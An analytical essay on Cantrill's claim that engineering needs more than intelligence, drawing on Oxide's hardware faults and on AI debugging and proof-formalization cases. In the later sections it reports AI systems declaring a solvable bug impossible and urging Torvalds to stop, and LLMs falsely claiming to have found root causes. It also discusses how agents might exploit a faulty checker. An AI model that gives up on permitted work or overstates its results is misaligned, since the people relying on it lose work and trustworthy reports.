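# The claim that intelligence alone is not enough for engineering

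## The claim, its authors and its terms

The claim that intelligence alone is not enough for engineering is a position in the debate about how far artificial intelligence (AI) can go. People who hold it think that building working technology takes not only good reasoning but also unwritten know-how, skilled hands, experiments that can't be rushed, persistence, colleagues, and someone accountable for the result. In *Intelligence is not enough*, Cantrill (2023) asked whether engineering is "an act of intelligence alone" and answered that it is not. From this he drew two much more contested conclusions: that AI cannot do engineering on its own, and that the danger of AI wiping out humanity is negligible.

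Bryan Cantrill is an American software engineer who has spent his career on the parts of computer systems that users never see. He helped create DTrace, a tool for watching what a running system does, and was head of engineering and later chief technology officer at the cloud company Joyent. In 2019 he co-founded Oxide Computer Company, which makes server computers for businesses. Oxide designs most of the machine from scratch, including the computer, the network switch, the backplane (the fixed wiring that connects the parts inside the cabinet) and the software, from the firmware that starts the chips to the programs that manage the whole installation. Cantrill has this work in mind when he talks about engineering, and almost all of his evidence comes from it.

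Cantrill gave the talk *Intelligence is not Enough* in October 2023 at Monktoberfest, a conference run by the analyst firm RedMonk. The talk starts from a post on X by someone who had reluctantly come to support a pause in AI research. The writer called intelligence the most powerful force in the world, put the chance of annihilation by artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do) at 5 percent, and complained that nobody had offered a substantial counter-argument. Cantrill thought the 5 percent had no method behind it. He also disliked what the fear might justify, and said an enforced pause would be "brazenly authoritarian".

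Cantrill had tried out the rebuttal in June 2023 with his co-host Adam Leventhal, in the episode *Okay, Doomer*. *Okay, Doomer* argues that the hardware and systems in the feared scenarios are incredibly hard to get right. According to the episode notes, it was prompted by a tweet from Liron Shapira, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Shapira answered Cantrill's talk at length in *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering* (2025). He sums up Cantrill's position as the view that physical engineering is too complex for any AI to do better than teams of human engineers, and adds, "I completely disagree." In an annotated list of his talks, Cantrill says he is unsure that the talk worked as a rebuttal, but he stands by its message about engineering.

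### Cantrill's argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this.

1. Most scenarios in which AI kills everyone, once somebody makes them concrete, require a new weapon.
2. A new weapon requires engineering.
3. Engineering requires traits beyond intelligence: resilience, teamwork, rigor, optimism, curiosity.
4. Computer programs lack those traits.
5. So AI can be a useful tool for engineers but cannot engineer autonomously, and the risk of extinction from it is "de minimis", too small to count.

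Cantrill lists three concrete fears: a program that gets hold of nuclear weapons, one that makes a novel bioweapon, and one that develops molecular nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules). He leaves out the nuclear case because, he says, serious people have worked on it since the start of the atomic age, which is why the first premise needs the word "most". He also leaves out what an AI would want, how it would manufacture anything and how people would fight back. He plainly has doubts about all of these, but he thinks refuting one part of the argument, the engineering, is enough.

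He bases the third premise on experience. While Oxide was building its first machine, the team hit a series of hardware and software faults, any one of which could have ended the company, and he credits the fixes to the team's character. He also argues that no sensible firm would choose engineers by exam score alone. Oxide has written down the traits he means as company values. It defines resilience as persisting through setbacks, and rigor as getting to the root of a problem when treating the symptom would be easier.

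Cantrill admits that he cannot speak to bioweapons or nanotechnology. But he argues that a new server is surely simpler than either, so if intelligence is not enough for the server, it will not be enough for them.

Cantrill gives the fourth premise the least support, although his conclusion about autonomy depends on it. His slides have one line on it, that programs "do not have willpower, desire, or drive", and in the talk he adds little beyond saying that he does not see AI having teamwork. Moving from the conclusion about autonomy to a negligible risk of extinction requires further premises. Cantrill does not conclude that AI is harmless. He expects it to amplify familiar problems such as racism and economic dislocation, and he wants governments to enforce the regulations they already have.

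Cantrill defines engineering as making new things within the constraints of physical and mathematical reality, and he also calls it "the act of learning from failure". A fuller definition is making things that work under physical, mathematical and economic constraints, including testing, repair and deployment. By this definition, a program that designs a circuit but leaves other people to find out why it will not start has done only part of the job. The slides do not define "autonomously". A reasonable reading is that autonomous engineering means taking a project from a stated need to a working, accepted product without human help. This differs from Shapira's paraphrase, which is about doing the work *better* than human teams. A program could work unaided and still be worse than Oxide's engineers, or be far better at most of the work and still need a person at two or three points.

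Cantrill has since become more positive about large language models (LLMs, the programs behind today's chatbots), but he still calls them a tool. Oxide's staff guidelines encourage their use and rate them as amazingly good at writing code, but call them "but a tool" and hold the employee responsible for the output. In *The peril of laziness lost*, Cantrill (2026) says that LLMs also lack laziness. Programmers use the word half-jokingly for the way people with limited time look for simple designs to avoid dealing with clumsy ones later. He argues that because work takes an LLM no effort, nothing pushes it to keep a system small.

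This is a little at odds with the talk. The complaint in 2023 was that programs had too little drive, and in 2026 it is that they have too little reluctance. Both could be true, but the first problem would lead to abandoned projects and the second to bloated ones. The newer complaint is also mainly about the quality of what gets built.

Cantrill has not softened his position on extinction. *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026) opens with a prank from his student days, a false alarm about a computer virus that caused panic in a crowded lab. The post responds to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, who had said publicly that many researchers there believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the passages Willison (2026) quotes, Cantrill argues that Coxon is no expert on bioweapons or critical infrastructure, and that people who raise such an alarm must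 explain how it would happen. This argument does not depend on his premises about willpower and teamwork.

### Kelly's version

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticizes the idea of the Singularity, in which a machine smarter than people soon designs still smarter ones, and these quickly solve whatever technical problems remain. Kelly sees nothing in the makeup of the universe or of minds that rules out a machine as smart as a person, and he thinks a smarter one is probable, quite possibly well before 2045. But he doubts that rapid solutions would follow. In the story he quotes, the new AI takes hours to work out how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives the ingredients of a working nanomachine by courier. Kelly replies that this confuses intelligence with work. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief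 that problems can be solved just by thinking about them smartly enough, and he objects that knowledge of the physical world requires experiments, which take time however fast the thinker is.

Kelly and Cantrill both say that intelligence is not enough, and both apply the point to nanotechnology, but they differ on what else is needed. Cantrill emphasizes the character of whoever does the work. Kelly thinks the missing element is data that nobody has collected yet, and his essay doesn't rule out a machine running the experiments and collecting that data itself. He expects a very capable AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no human would.

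Different evidence would count against Cantrill and Kelly. If a program designed, debugged and delivered a new server with no human help, but took ten years to do it, Cantrill would be wrong and Kelly's claim would be unaffected. If a program worked out how cells age in an afternoon, by thought alone, and people did all the practical work that followed, that would be strong evidence against Kelly's claim but not against Cantrill's.

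### Three strengths of the claim

"Intelligence is not enough" can mean at least three things, and the talk moves between them.

The weak version is that engineering needs other inputs too: parts, money, instruments, permission, time and other people. Hardly anybody denies this, but it still has consequences. When thinking becomes fast and plentiful, the remaining inputs become the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* makes roughly this claim, which is much milder than saying a program cannot do the work. It divides software work into deciding, executing and delivering, and holds that AI compresses the executing layer but that "capability improvements alone" will not overcome the other two layers' resistance to automation.

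The middle version of the claim is that engineers need some knowledge that they can't get by reading and reasoning, because no one has written it down, the documents are wrong, or nobody has run the test yet. Kelly's essay and some of Cantrill's best material fall under this version. Cantrill says the breakthroughs at Oxide were often things that "shouldn't" have worked. In *Notes from Bryan Cantrill’s “Intelligence is not Enough”*, a sympathetic summary, Nielsen takes the talk's main point to be that an artificial superintelligence would never have suggested those fixes, because all the available documentation and reasoning pointed away from them. If so, the reasoner is limited by what it has been able to observe, and a program that could take measurements and try things out would face the same limit as a person.

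The strong version is that software cannot have some of the traits that engineering needs. This is Cantrill's fourth premise, and it is the only one of the three versions that leads to "cannot engineer autonomously". It can be read as a report on the programs of 2023, which newer programs may put out of date, or as a claim about programs in general. Cantrill seems to intend the second reading, because he calls the traits "human attributes" and the talk's subtitle is *The humanity of engineering*. Whether a program can have a trait also depends on how the trait is defined. Persistence could mean wanting to succeed, which raises the question of whether a program can want anything, or it could mean continuing to try sensible things after many failures, in which case observers can watch a program and count how often it does so.

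Evidence for one version of the claim does not by itself support the next. A fault that no manual describes supports the middle version directly. It would support the strong version only if people could find it and programs with the same access to the machine could not.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Much of the disagreement depends on what "intelligence" means. In a narrow sense, it is the ability to draw correct conclusions and make good plans from given information. In a broad sense, it also includes seeking new information, choosing experiments, and pursuing a goal until it is reached.

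A lock with an unrecorded three-digit combination illustrates the difference between narrow and broad intelligence. Someone with perfect narrow intelligence and a full description of the lock still has only a one in a thousand chance of naming the combination, because the description doesn't contain it and reasoning can't supply it. Someone with broad intelligence tries the numbers in order from 000 and, at five seconds a try, opens the lock in under an hour and a half. So "intelligence is not enough to open this lock" is true only in the narrow sense, provided that the person can reach the dial and has enough time.

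Cantrill appears to use "intelligence" in the narrow sense, since he keeps comparing it to what an exam measures. He would say that someone still turning the dial at number 800 is showing resilience. The people he answers tend to use the word more broadly when they call intelligence the most powerful force in the world, and they count that persistence as part of it.

Neither definition of intelligence settles whether programs have curiosity and persistence. Under the narrow definition, the third premise is easy to grant, and the argument depends on the fourth, which is about whether they do. Under the broad definition, curiosity and persistence are part of intelligence, so much of the third premise no longer holds, but whether any program is intelligent in that sense depends on the same factual question.

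### Language models and agents

Most of the programs at issue today are built on language models, which predict how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model, using an enormous body of writing, until its predictions are good. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and write code. By itself, the model takes in text and puts out text. If the answer to a question depends on a measurement that nobody has made, the model can only produce a guess or a statement that the measurement is missing.

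An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a set of permitted actions, such as searching the web, running code or operating an instrument. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model signals that it has reached the goal or when it hits its time or spending limit.

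In his slides, Cantrill refers to "a computer program" and does not draw this distinction, but it bears on his argument. A language model working only from a manual is like the person with the description of the lock. An agent that can turn the dial has the means to do what the broad sense requires, though it may not use them well. Agents can also work in groups. No engineer at Oxide took the machine from a stated need to a finished product alone, and Cantrill's emphasis on teamwork suggests comparing a group of agents with a team of people.

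## Finding faults that no document describes

Cantrill's evidence that engineering takes more than intelligence comes mainly from five faults in Oxide's first server. The earliest appeared during bring-up, when engineers first power a new circuit board and work out why it doesn't run. Cantrill thinks each of the five revealed an emergent property, often at the boundary between two parts. Emergent faults arise from how parts interact, even though each part passes its own checks. They are hard to find by reading because a manual usually covers one part, and the part's maker may never have seen it next to the others.

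### The processor that would not start

A processor starts in a state called reset, in which it executes nothing, and should leave it once its power is steady. Oxide's AMD processor never left reset, even though the team followed the documented power-up sequence. The processor was inactive for 1.25 seconds, and then the sequence began again.

The natural guess was that the power was slightly off, but it looked good, and improving it changed nothing. In *Andreessen's Folly*, a talk from late 2025, Cantrill recalls AMD telling the team that it had never seen power so good. The engineers then tried pins on the processor that shouldn't have mattered. One carried a keyboard reset signal, though the server chip would never have a keyboard. AMD had told them they could leave this pin unconnected but now wondered about it. An engineer hand-soldered a wire to tie the pin to ground, but the processor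 still did not start.

After several weeks the team found the cause in the voltage regulator, the chip that sets the processor's supply voltage. The processor sends the regulator a digital request for a particular voltage. The regulator should set that voltage and then send back a completion message. Oxide's regulator set the voltage correctly but, because of a bug in its firmware, never sent the message, so the processor stopped waiting and began again. AMD's test tool plugs into the processor's socket and measures the power, but it did not check for the message, so the regulator had passed. With corrected firmware in the regulator, the processor came out of reset.

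Renesas, which makes the regulator, had already fixed the bug. Its engineer told Oxide that it should have got in touch much sooner. Oxide had held off asking because it wanted to be sure that the mistake was not its own.

### The resistor

The next part that would not leave reset was the network chip, made by Chelsio. In *More Tales from the Bringup Lab* (2022), an episode of the company's podcast, Oxide and Friends, the engineers say they first suspected the clock, the steady pulse that paces the chip's work, because it looked poor on their instruments. They did find a fault there. The board needed one oscillator but had two, because the team had allowed for either part during a shortage and the factory had fitted both. After two days or more of work on this, they fed in the best clock signal they could make from outside, and the chip still failed in exactly the same way.

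Rick Altherr, another Oxide engineer, took a Chelsio card that worked and altered it step by step to match Oxide's design, to see which change would break it. The card stopped working on about the third change, when he replaced a strap resistor. A strap resistor holds a pin at a high or low voltage while the chip starts, and the chip reads the pin as a setting. This one selected the clock source. The working card had a resistor of about 500 ohms, and Altherr had replaced it with the 10,000-ohm resistor on Oxide's parts list. His colleagues had already tried 1,000 ohms on their own boards, which should have been low enough according to the specification they had. The chip started when they fitted a 499-ohm resistor instead.

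The reason is that the chip has a resistor of its own inside, a pull-up, which pulls the same pin towards the supply voltage. The two resistors form a voltage divider, and the pin settles at a voltage between the supply and ground:

pin voltage = supply voltage × external resistor ÷ (external resistor + internal pull-up)

Suppose the supply is 3.3 volts, the internal pull-up is 2K, and the chip reads anything below 0.8 volts as a zero. These are not Chelsio's figures. With a 1K external resistor, the pin sits at 3.3 × 1,000 ÷ 3,000, or 1.1 volts, which is too high to read as a zero. With 499 ohms, it sits at 0.66 volts, and the chip reads the zero the designers intended. Under these assumptions, any external resistor above 640 ohms fails.

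Internal pull-ups are often much weaker than this. The table adds a second column with an equally illustrative 50K pull-up.

| External resistor | Pin voltage with a 2K pull-up | Pin voltage with a 50K pull-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10K | 2.75 V | 0.55 V |
| 1K | 1.10 V | 0.06 V |
| 499 ohms | 0.66 V | 0.03 V |

With the weak pull-up, all three resistors work, and the 1K resistor has plenty of margin. The engineers' reasoning was sound for the chip they thought they had. One of them, Nathanael Huffman, said afterwards that they should have measured the voltage at the pin, which would have shown fairly clearly that it was not what they thought. With the illustrative figures, it would have been 1.1 volts instead of the nearly zero volts they expected.

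### A second reset and a wrong part

The same network chip connects to the processor over PCI Express (PCIe), a fast link made of several parallel lanes. Each time the machine starts, the two ends run a process called training to get every lane working. On some starts, some lanes failed to train. In most servers, software from the hardware's suppliers, called a BIOS, does the earliest start-up work. Oxide had replaced the BIOS with its own code, which was therefore an obvious possible cause.

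The engineers decoded a status record in the processor, which showed the step at which training failed but not why. They settled the question by resetting the network chip a second time, after which the lanes trained correctly. The team then found that conventional start-up software already sends two resets, probably for some long-forgotten device. According to Cantrill, Chelsio confirmed that its chips had had the flaw for 19 years. It had stayed hidden because other computers happened to work around it.

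The fourth fault was in a small card that connects the server to its solid-state drives. After a minor revision, the new cards responded on I2C, a slow two-wire connection for control messages, but had no PCIe connection. The previous version had worked, so the engineers suspected the revision and went through the changes to the schematic and layout, but found little. Then they inspected the card itself and saw that one of the chips was wrong. The factory had loaded the wrong reel into the machine that places components, so the cards had an inverter, which outputs the opposite of its input, instead of an AND gate, which outputs a one only when all its inputs are one.

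Finding this fault took about 80 minutes, while some of the others took weeks. Reworking about 1,200 cards took roughly 96 hours. The design documents for this card were correct, so studying them longer could only have confirmed that the card should work.

### The corrupted data

The fifth fault seemed to be in software. Oxide and Friends' *Adventures in Data Corruption* describes how servers sometimes failed to start after Oxide reinstalled their software over the network. In one round, about two of a dozen servers failed, and both worked after somebody repeated the update. The operating system on disk did not match its checksum, a number computed from data and used to detect changes in it.

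John Gallagher, who had worked on the installer, assumed that his code was writing to the disk incorrectly. Cantrill also expected the damage to be happening on the way to the disk. They did not have enough information to fix anything, so Gallagher added two more checksums, one when the data arrived from the network and one after the installer had written it. He expected the second to fail, but the first one failed. The corruption also turned out to be far more common than anyone had thought.

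Rain Paharia then ran the installer by hand and saw it fail about 10 to 15 percent of the time. The bad files had long runs of zeros where the originals had none. Paharia changed the networking code to make the program stop and print the data as soon as it found such a run. The program reported a run of zeros, but the data it then printed was correct. Moving the program to processor cores that had never run it made no difference.

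Leventhal made the breakthrough while looking through the memory addresses of the corrupted data without much of a theory. They all fell within about 600 kilobytes of a memory area of almost two gigabytes. He admitted on Oxide and Friends that he nearly kept this to himself because it felt like doing astrology on the numbers. But a colleague recognized the address as the place where the machine puts a temporary disk image while it starts up.

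Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations in memory using tables that the operating system maintains. To save time, the processor keeps recent translations in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Oxide's kernel, the core of its operating system, had failed to discard a translation that it used only during start-up. No program was using this translation, but modern processors speculate, meaning that they load things before it is clear whether a program needs them, and Oxide's processor occasionally loaded the leftover translation into the TLB. If an application had data at the same virtual address, the kernel could then copy incoming network data to the wrong place in physical memory.

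This may also explain the strange printout. The program read from the right place and got zeros. When the program printed the data, the kernel used the leftover mapping, so it read the correct data from the place where the kernel had mistakenly put it earlier.

Removing the leftover mapping stopped the corruption, but the team kept investigating because they could not yet explain why a kernel mapping should affect an ordinary program. Cantrill tested the idea about speculation by turning speculation off. Turning it all off made the machine extremely slow. Turning off only the speculative loading of translations for data greatly reduced the fault, and doing the same for instructions eliminated it. The engineers could then reproduce the behavior on one of AMD's own standard machines.

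AMD did not consider this a defect. Cantrill had a similar experience with Intel in the late 1990s, when he asked for a paragraph in the manual to warn other programmers and Intel declined.

### Would a superintelligence have suggested the fixes?

Cantrill's remark that a "hyper-intelligent super-being" would not suggest such fixes fits the resistor and the second reset, but not really the other three. Anyone who learned the cause would update faulty firmware, replace a wrong part or discard a stale mapping. The wrong part is also hardly an emergent fault, since a simple check of the card's components would have caught it. The keyboard pin should be counted too. Connecting it shouldn't have helped and didn't, and most such experiments presumably end the same way.

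The resistor is Cantrill's best example. Altherr said he probably would not have tried the experiment that led him to the answer if he had known that his colleagues had already fitted a 1K resistor.

But Chelsio's own reference design, the example circuit that a chipmaker gives its customers, contained a clue. Altherr mentions in passing that it used a 500-ohm resistor, where Oxide's schematic had 10,000 ohms. Nothing in the reference design explained why the value was so low, and Altherr thought it odd. Still, anyone who patiently compared the working design with the failing one could have listed the difference. A superintelligence with both schematics might well have asked about that resistor on the first day.

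More generally, the remark treats suggesting an experiment as if it meant predicting that the experiment will succeed. Once the chip has failed to start, a good reasoner knows that at least one of its beliefs about the board is false, and it should look for quick tests that could show which. A test that is unlikely to succeed can be well worth running if it takes ten minutes and the alternative is another week of being stuck. Altherr's method doesn't require a theory about which document is wrong. If a working board and a failing one differ in 64 ways, and exactly one difference is to blame, then changing half of the remaining suspects at a time finds it in six rounds, though someone has to solder the changes.

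In most of these cases, the engineers lacked a fact, namely that a message was missing, that a pin was at the wrong voltage, or that a chip had the wrong part number on it. Thinking harder might have led them to rank the right cause higher among the possibilities, but someone still had to check it. This supports the middle version of the claim, for people as much as for programs. None of the five faults supports the strong version, because nobody gave a program the same instruments and let it look for the fault.

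A later fault shows even more plainly why documents can't be enough. Every day or two, all ten drives in one server reset at once. Cantrill says the team first suspected the drives, and then its own start-up code. They changed the server's firmware so that small controllers next to the drives would record the lowest voltage they measured, and found that the supply was dipping from 12 volts to about 8 for a few milliseconds. Only the drives could not tolerate the dip. The cause was a power converter that malfunctioned in about 3 percent of Oxide's servers. Its maker could not reproduce the fault at first, and later traced it to a circuit so close to its limits that ordinary variation between components could push it past them. The schematic is the same for good and bad converters, so engineers can only tell them apart by measuring.

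By contrast, *A disappearing Service Processor* (Abbott, 2025) describes a fault at Oxide that the manuals did explain. The small processor that manages a newer server kept dropping off the network. The team suspected the connection between this processor and a programmable chip, and tested this by building a version of the chip that deliberately jammed the connection, which produced very similar symptoms. They corrected some timings, and the fault did not appear for several weeks. Then an unrelated software change brought it back, and it appeared within 10 to 20 minutes, when before it had sometimes taken more than a day.

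That allowed many more experiments, none of which helped. The engineers got the idea that helped from rereading Arm's manual, which strongly recommends against handling the same region of memory under two different sets of rules. Their processor was doing this, with the rules depending on which software was running. The engineers moved the connection to a different address and have not seen the fault since.

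Abbott's team had the relevant pages but had to work out that they were relevant. Language models are good at recalling details from across long manuals, so a model might have saved people a good deal of time on a fault like this. The experiments also helped by narrowing the search to one connection before anyone found the right page.

### AI in fault diagnosis

Oxide advises its staff not to rely on an LLM to find a fault, but says it can act as an "animatronic rubber duck". Some programmers explain a problem aloud to a toy duck because explaining it often prompts the next question. Oxide thinks an engineer with a difficult bug perhaps has little to gain from trying an LLM, but also little to lose, as long as it doesn't replace working with colleagues.

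In a more impressive example from the same passage, LLMs have diagnosed problems on an I2C connection from a screenshot of an oscilloscope, an instrument that plots voltage against time. Oxide gives no details, so we can't tell how hard the problems were or how often the same approach fails. Still, interpreting a trace like that is real diagnostic work on physical hardware. The LLM worked from a measurement that someone had made by choosing the wires, attaching the probes and capturing the right moment.

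*Automating Linux Kernel Crash Analysis with LLMs* (Arges, 2026) describes crash analysis at Cloudflare, which runs Linux servers in more than 330 cities. Cloudflare's monitoring system receives about a million error events a month and groups them into about 80 issues, which very few people are available to investigate. When a Linux kernel crashes badly enough, the machine can save a copy of its memory, called a crash dump. An engineer then searches the dump for the cause, tries to reproduce the crash, and writes or finds a fix.

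Cloudflare's engineers first gave an AI agent the tool they use to examine crash dumps and let it learn by doing. It found a real bug and proposed a fix almost identical to one that another developer had just posted publicly. The match suggests that the analysis was sound, but Arges complained that the agent should have searched the mailing lists first. Arges also considered the evidence weak because the agent had neither reproduced the crash nor tested anything.

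The second attempt gave the LLM less freedom. An ordinary program ran a fixed loop in which the LLM proposed a cause and wrote code to trigger the crash, and the program ran that code and returned the result. The program also traced the kernel during each run to check that the code had reached the suspected part and had not caused some other crash. The runs became more systematic, but they took a long time and sometimes got stuck, and Arges concluded that the process needed more guidance from people.

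Arges describes two cases. In the first, an agent analyzed a crash dump and identified a race, a fault in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. It supported this with values from the processor's registers and memory. Reproducing the race was difficult and required kernel changes that made the unlucky timing more likely. Cloudflare tested a patch with some success and posted it for comment, but a different fix eventually resolved the problem. In the second case, the agent found two separate bugs where the engineers had at first seen one, and it built a working reproduction. The fix was to add existing patches to the older kernel version Cloudflare was running.

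The LLMs also produced false claims of having found the root cause or the "smoking gun". Arges advises engineers to treat every such claim as a hypothesis until a test confirms it, and to keep a list of rejected ideas so that the agent doesn't return to them. Switching to a different model can help when one gets stuck. He sees the biggest gains in tedious work, such as following chains of memory addresses and searching old discussions, but still thinks the intuition comes from people.

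These examples all come from one company, were chosen for a conference talk, and don't include a success rate. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a program can only repeat what is in the documents. The agents read evidence from a particular failed machine, formed an explanation that was not in any manual, and in some cases tested it. They also had easier conditions than Oxide's hardware engineers do. The machine has already recorded a large amount of data in the crash dump, and an agent can start a test kernel in a virtual machine, crash it and try again without anyone having to work on physical hardware.

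By that standard, Oxide's five faults differ. The engineers tracked down the data corruption almost entirely through software, much of it in remote sessions over a shared screen, and they found the second reset by repeatedly changing the start-up code. An agent with the same access could have run those experiments, though it might not have thought of them. For the keyboard pin, the resistor and the misplaced inverter, someone had to solder a wire, swap a component or look at the card.

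## Persistence, curiosity and teamwork

Oxide needed more than instruments to find its five faults. In the talk, Cantrill credits the team's character, and even says that solving these problems "had nothing to do with our collective intelligence as a team". He must be exaggerating, because somebody had to work out what a leftover memory mapping could do. But he builds on this to make a serious claim, that programs lack willpower, drive and the deeper human qualities "required to do the experimentation necessary to actually engineer".

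### What a trait does and what it is like to have it

Each of the five traits he names covers a way of behaving and the experience that goes with it in people.

| Trait | What it does in the work | What it is like to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Starts another attempt after a failed one | Being disappointed and carrying on |
| Curiosity | Follows up a result that looks odd | Being bothered by not knowing |
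| Teamwork | Pools facts that different people hold | Trusting colleagues and not wanting to let them down |
| Rigor | Holds back a conclusion until a check confirms it | Discomfort with loose ends |
| Optimism | Rates the chance of success high enough to justify another try | Hope |

Hardware responds only to what engineers do, whatever they feel. Oxide's processor left reset once the voltage regulator sent its completion message, and it would have done so regardless of how the person who loaded the new firmware felt. A program that ran the same experiments would have got the same result. Engineering therefore needs the behavior that these traits produce, and the feelings that come with them matter only if nothing can behave that way without having those feelings.

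Cantrill could reply that in people the feelings cause the behavior. Oxide's engineers presumably kept going partly because they feared losing the company. A program that doesn't care might persist in situations where its training rewarded persistence but stop in unfamiliar ones, where engineers need persistence most. This worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about behavior, so researchers can test it by giving programs long jobs in which many attempts fail.

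### Torvalds's graphics bug

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system and still leads work on its kernel, had a job like that in August 2026. On a computer with an Intel graphics card, the program that displays the login screen kept restarting. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Endures A Debug Session From Hell, 'Enormously Helped' By AI* (2026), there was a mismatch over where the card's usable memory ended. The driver, the part of the kernel that controls the card, was handing out a region called the flat CCS storage as if it were ordinary graphics memory. Torvalds's fix, which stops this, is now in the Linux source code, and the developers plan to copy it to older versions.

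Finding the cause took 24 debugging patches and 18 boots. A debugging patch is a temporary change that makes the kernel record more about what it is doing, and each boot means restarting the machine with the changed kernel to see what happens.

In remarks that Willison (2026) quotes, Torvalds says that an AI, which he does not name, helped enormously with a debugging problem and did much of the grunt-work. But several times it declared the problem "impossible and unsolvable" and proposed writing a report instead. When Torvalds pushed, it went back to adding debugging code and analyzing the output. He suspects that the people who trained it "may not be quite as stubborn as I am".

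The AI was wrong, and if Torvalds had believed it, the bug would still be there. In this session a person decided to continue, as Cantrill would have predicted. One case can't show how often this happens, and nobody repeated the session with a different model or with an instruction never to stop. Torvalds's remarks also don't make clear whether he only told the AI to keep going, which a two-line script could do, or suggested what to check, such as where the usable memory ends, which such a script could not do.

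Deciding when to stop depends partly on estimating probabilities. Suppose that each boot has a 1 in 18 chance of revealing the cause. The chance that the first 17 boots all fail is then (17/18)^17, or about 38 percent, even though the bug is solvable. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence that a bug is impossible to solve. Torvalds has decades of experience with bugs that looked hopeless, while the AI may simply have estimated its chances poorly. The two-line script would have been enough in that case, but it would also waste money on problems that have no solution.

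Something similar happened in mathematics. Anthropic (2026) reports that its language model, Claude, was at first skeptical of a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, but reached it "after some encouraging prompts". Anthropic guesses that Claude had learned from its training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, part of what looks like a lack of willpower is an outdated belief, which developers can probably correct more easily than they could instill a desire to persist. Two Slashdot commenters also described Claude making excuses or suggesting that further work wasn't worthwhile, though these are only anecdotes.

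### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

In the same month, a group of Claude agents kept working for eleven days on formalizing a simplified version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalizing it means rewriting the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The formal version has to include the steps that human proofs skip because experts find them obvious, as well as the centuries of earlier work that those proofs rely on. Mathematicians expected this to take years, and a project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London has funding until 2029 for a first phase that does not aim at a complete proof.

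Anthropic says that dozens of agents proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem, including unsuccessful reasoning.

The agents often misjudged how hard the work was. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, records that on the morning of the fifth day their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part. They finished it that evening. On the tenth day an agent took over a step that another had estimated would take weeks and completed it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part. The pessimistic estimates did not stop the work in either case. The agents also underestimated some tasks. One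 expected a lemma, a smaller result used to prove a larger one, to take a few days, but another saw that it depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months. Claude chose most of the excerpts in the timeline itself, so they can't show which kind of mistake was more common.

The timeline also shows curiosity, in the sense of following up an oddity. On the eighth day, an agent's calculation contradicted a published result by the mathematician Kenneth Ribet. The agent rechecked its reasoning and found a step it had missed. Oxide's data corruption called for more curiosity, because the failed installations worked on a second try. A program whose only goal was a successful installation could have retried and reported success. The engineers had to care about the first failure even after the second attempt worked.

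In the Fermat run, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, occasionally commented on priorities and "offered encouragement", but according to Anthropic they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, gave instructions such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. The proof is public and other people can check it, but the account of how little help the agents had is Anthropic's own.

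### Does a checkable goal explain the persistence?

A goal is checkable if a test can confirm its achievement without relying on human opinion, and a proof in Lean is one of the clearest examples. Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that Buzzard thought AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof. He said language models tend to fill gaps with plausible filler and, unlike human colleagues, don't risk their reputations by being wrong. The following month, agents formalized a proof of about that length, though they had an existing argument to follow and Buzzard had been talking about creating one. Lean rejects a gap however plausible the filler is, so during the formalization it served some of the purpose that fear of embarrassment serves for mathematicians. A program can therefore produce rigorous results if something outside it checks them.

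But a checkable goal can't be the whole explanation, because Torvalds's AI had one too, which was for the login screen to stay up. The Fermat agents had at least three other advantages.

They knew that a proof of the theorem existed, so they had no good reason to declare the task impossible. Wiles did not have this assurance. After a reviewer found a gap in his 1993 proof, he spent a year trying to repair it, and was close to giving up when he realized that an approach he had discarded would work.

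The agents also had thousands of smaller goals, each with its own check, so they could see progress every hour. A failed boot, by contrast, may give no indication of how close the answer is. On Oxide and Friends, Oxide engineer David Crespo says that in ordinary programming, too, LLMs do better when a signal, such as passing tests, shows them when they have finished and how far they still have to go.

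Finally, no single agent could end the project. On the tenth day, one set aside a statement that it thought would take it all night, and replaced it with an easier version for others to work on. That was sensible, and the project continued. Torvalds was working with one AI, so the search would have ended if he had accepted its advice to stop.

This suggests that persistence can come from how the work is set up as much as from the model. The same is true of people to some extent, since an engineer who would happily go home may stay because a colleague is still working.

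Working for days to pass a check is risky, because the check may be faulty and an agent that tries hard enough may find the fault before it finds a solution. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a very short bogus proof of the same theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. It gives little reason to doubt Claude's proof, because Anthropic had also run that proof through nanoda, an independently written version of Lean's core checker, and a false proof would have had to get past both.

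Agents may also neglect qualities the test doesn't measure. In its own assessment of the Fermat proof, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Upgrading to a newer version of Lean and its main library meant repairing 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files individually. Lean checks only whether the proof is correct, and by that standard the agents succeeded completely. But the result is poor as something for people to read and maintain, which fits Cantrill's complaint that LLMs lack the laziness that keeps a system small.

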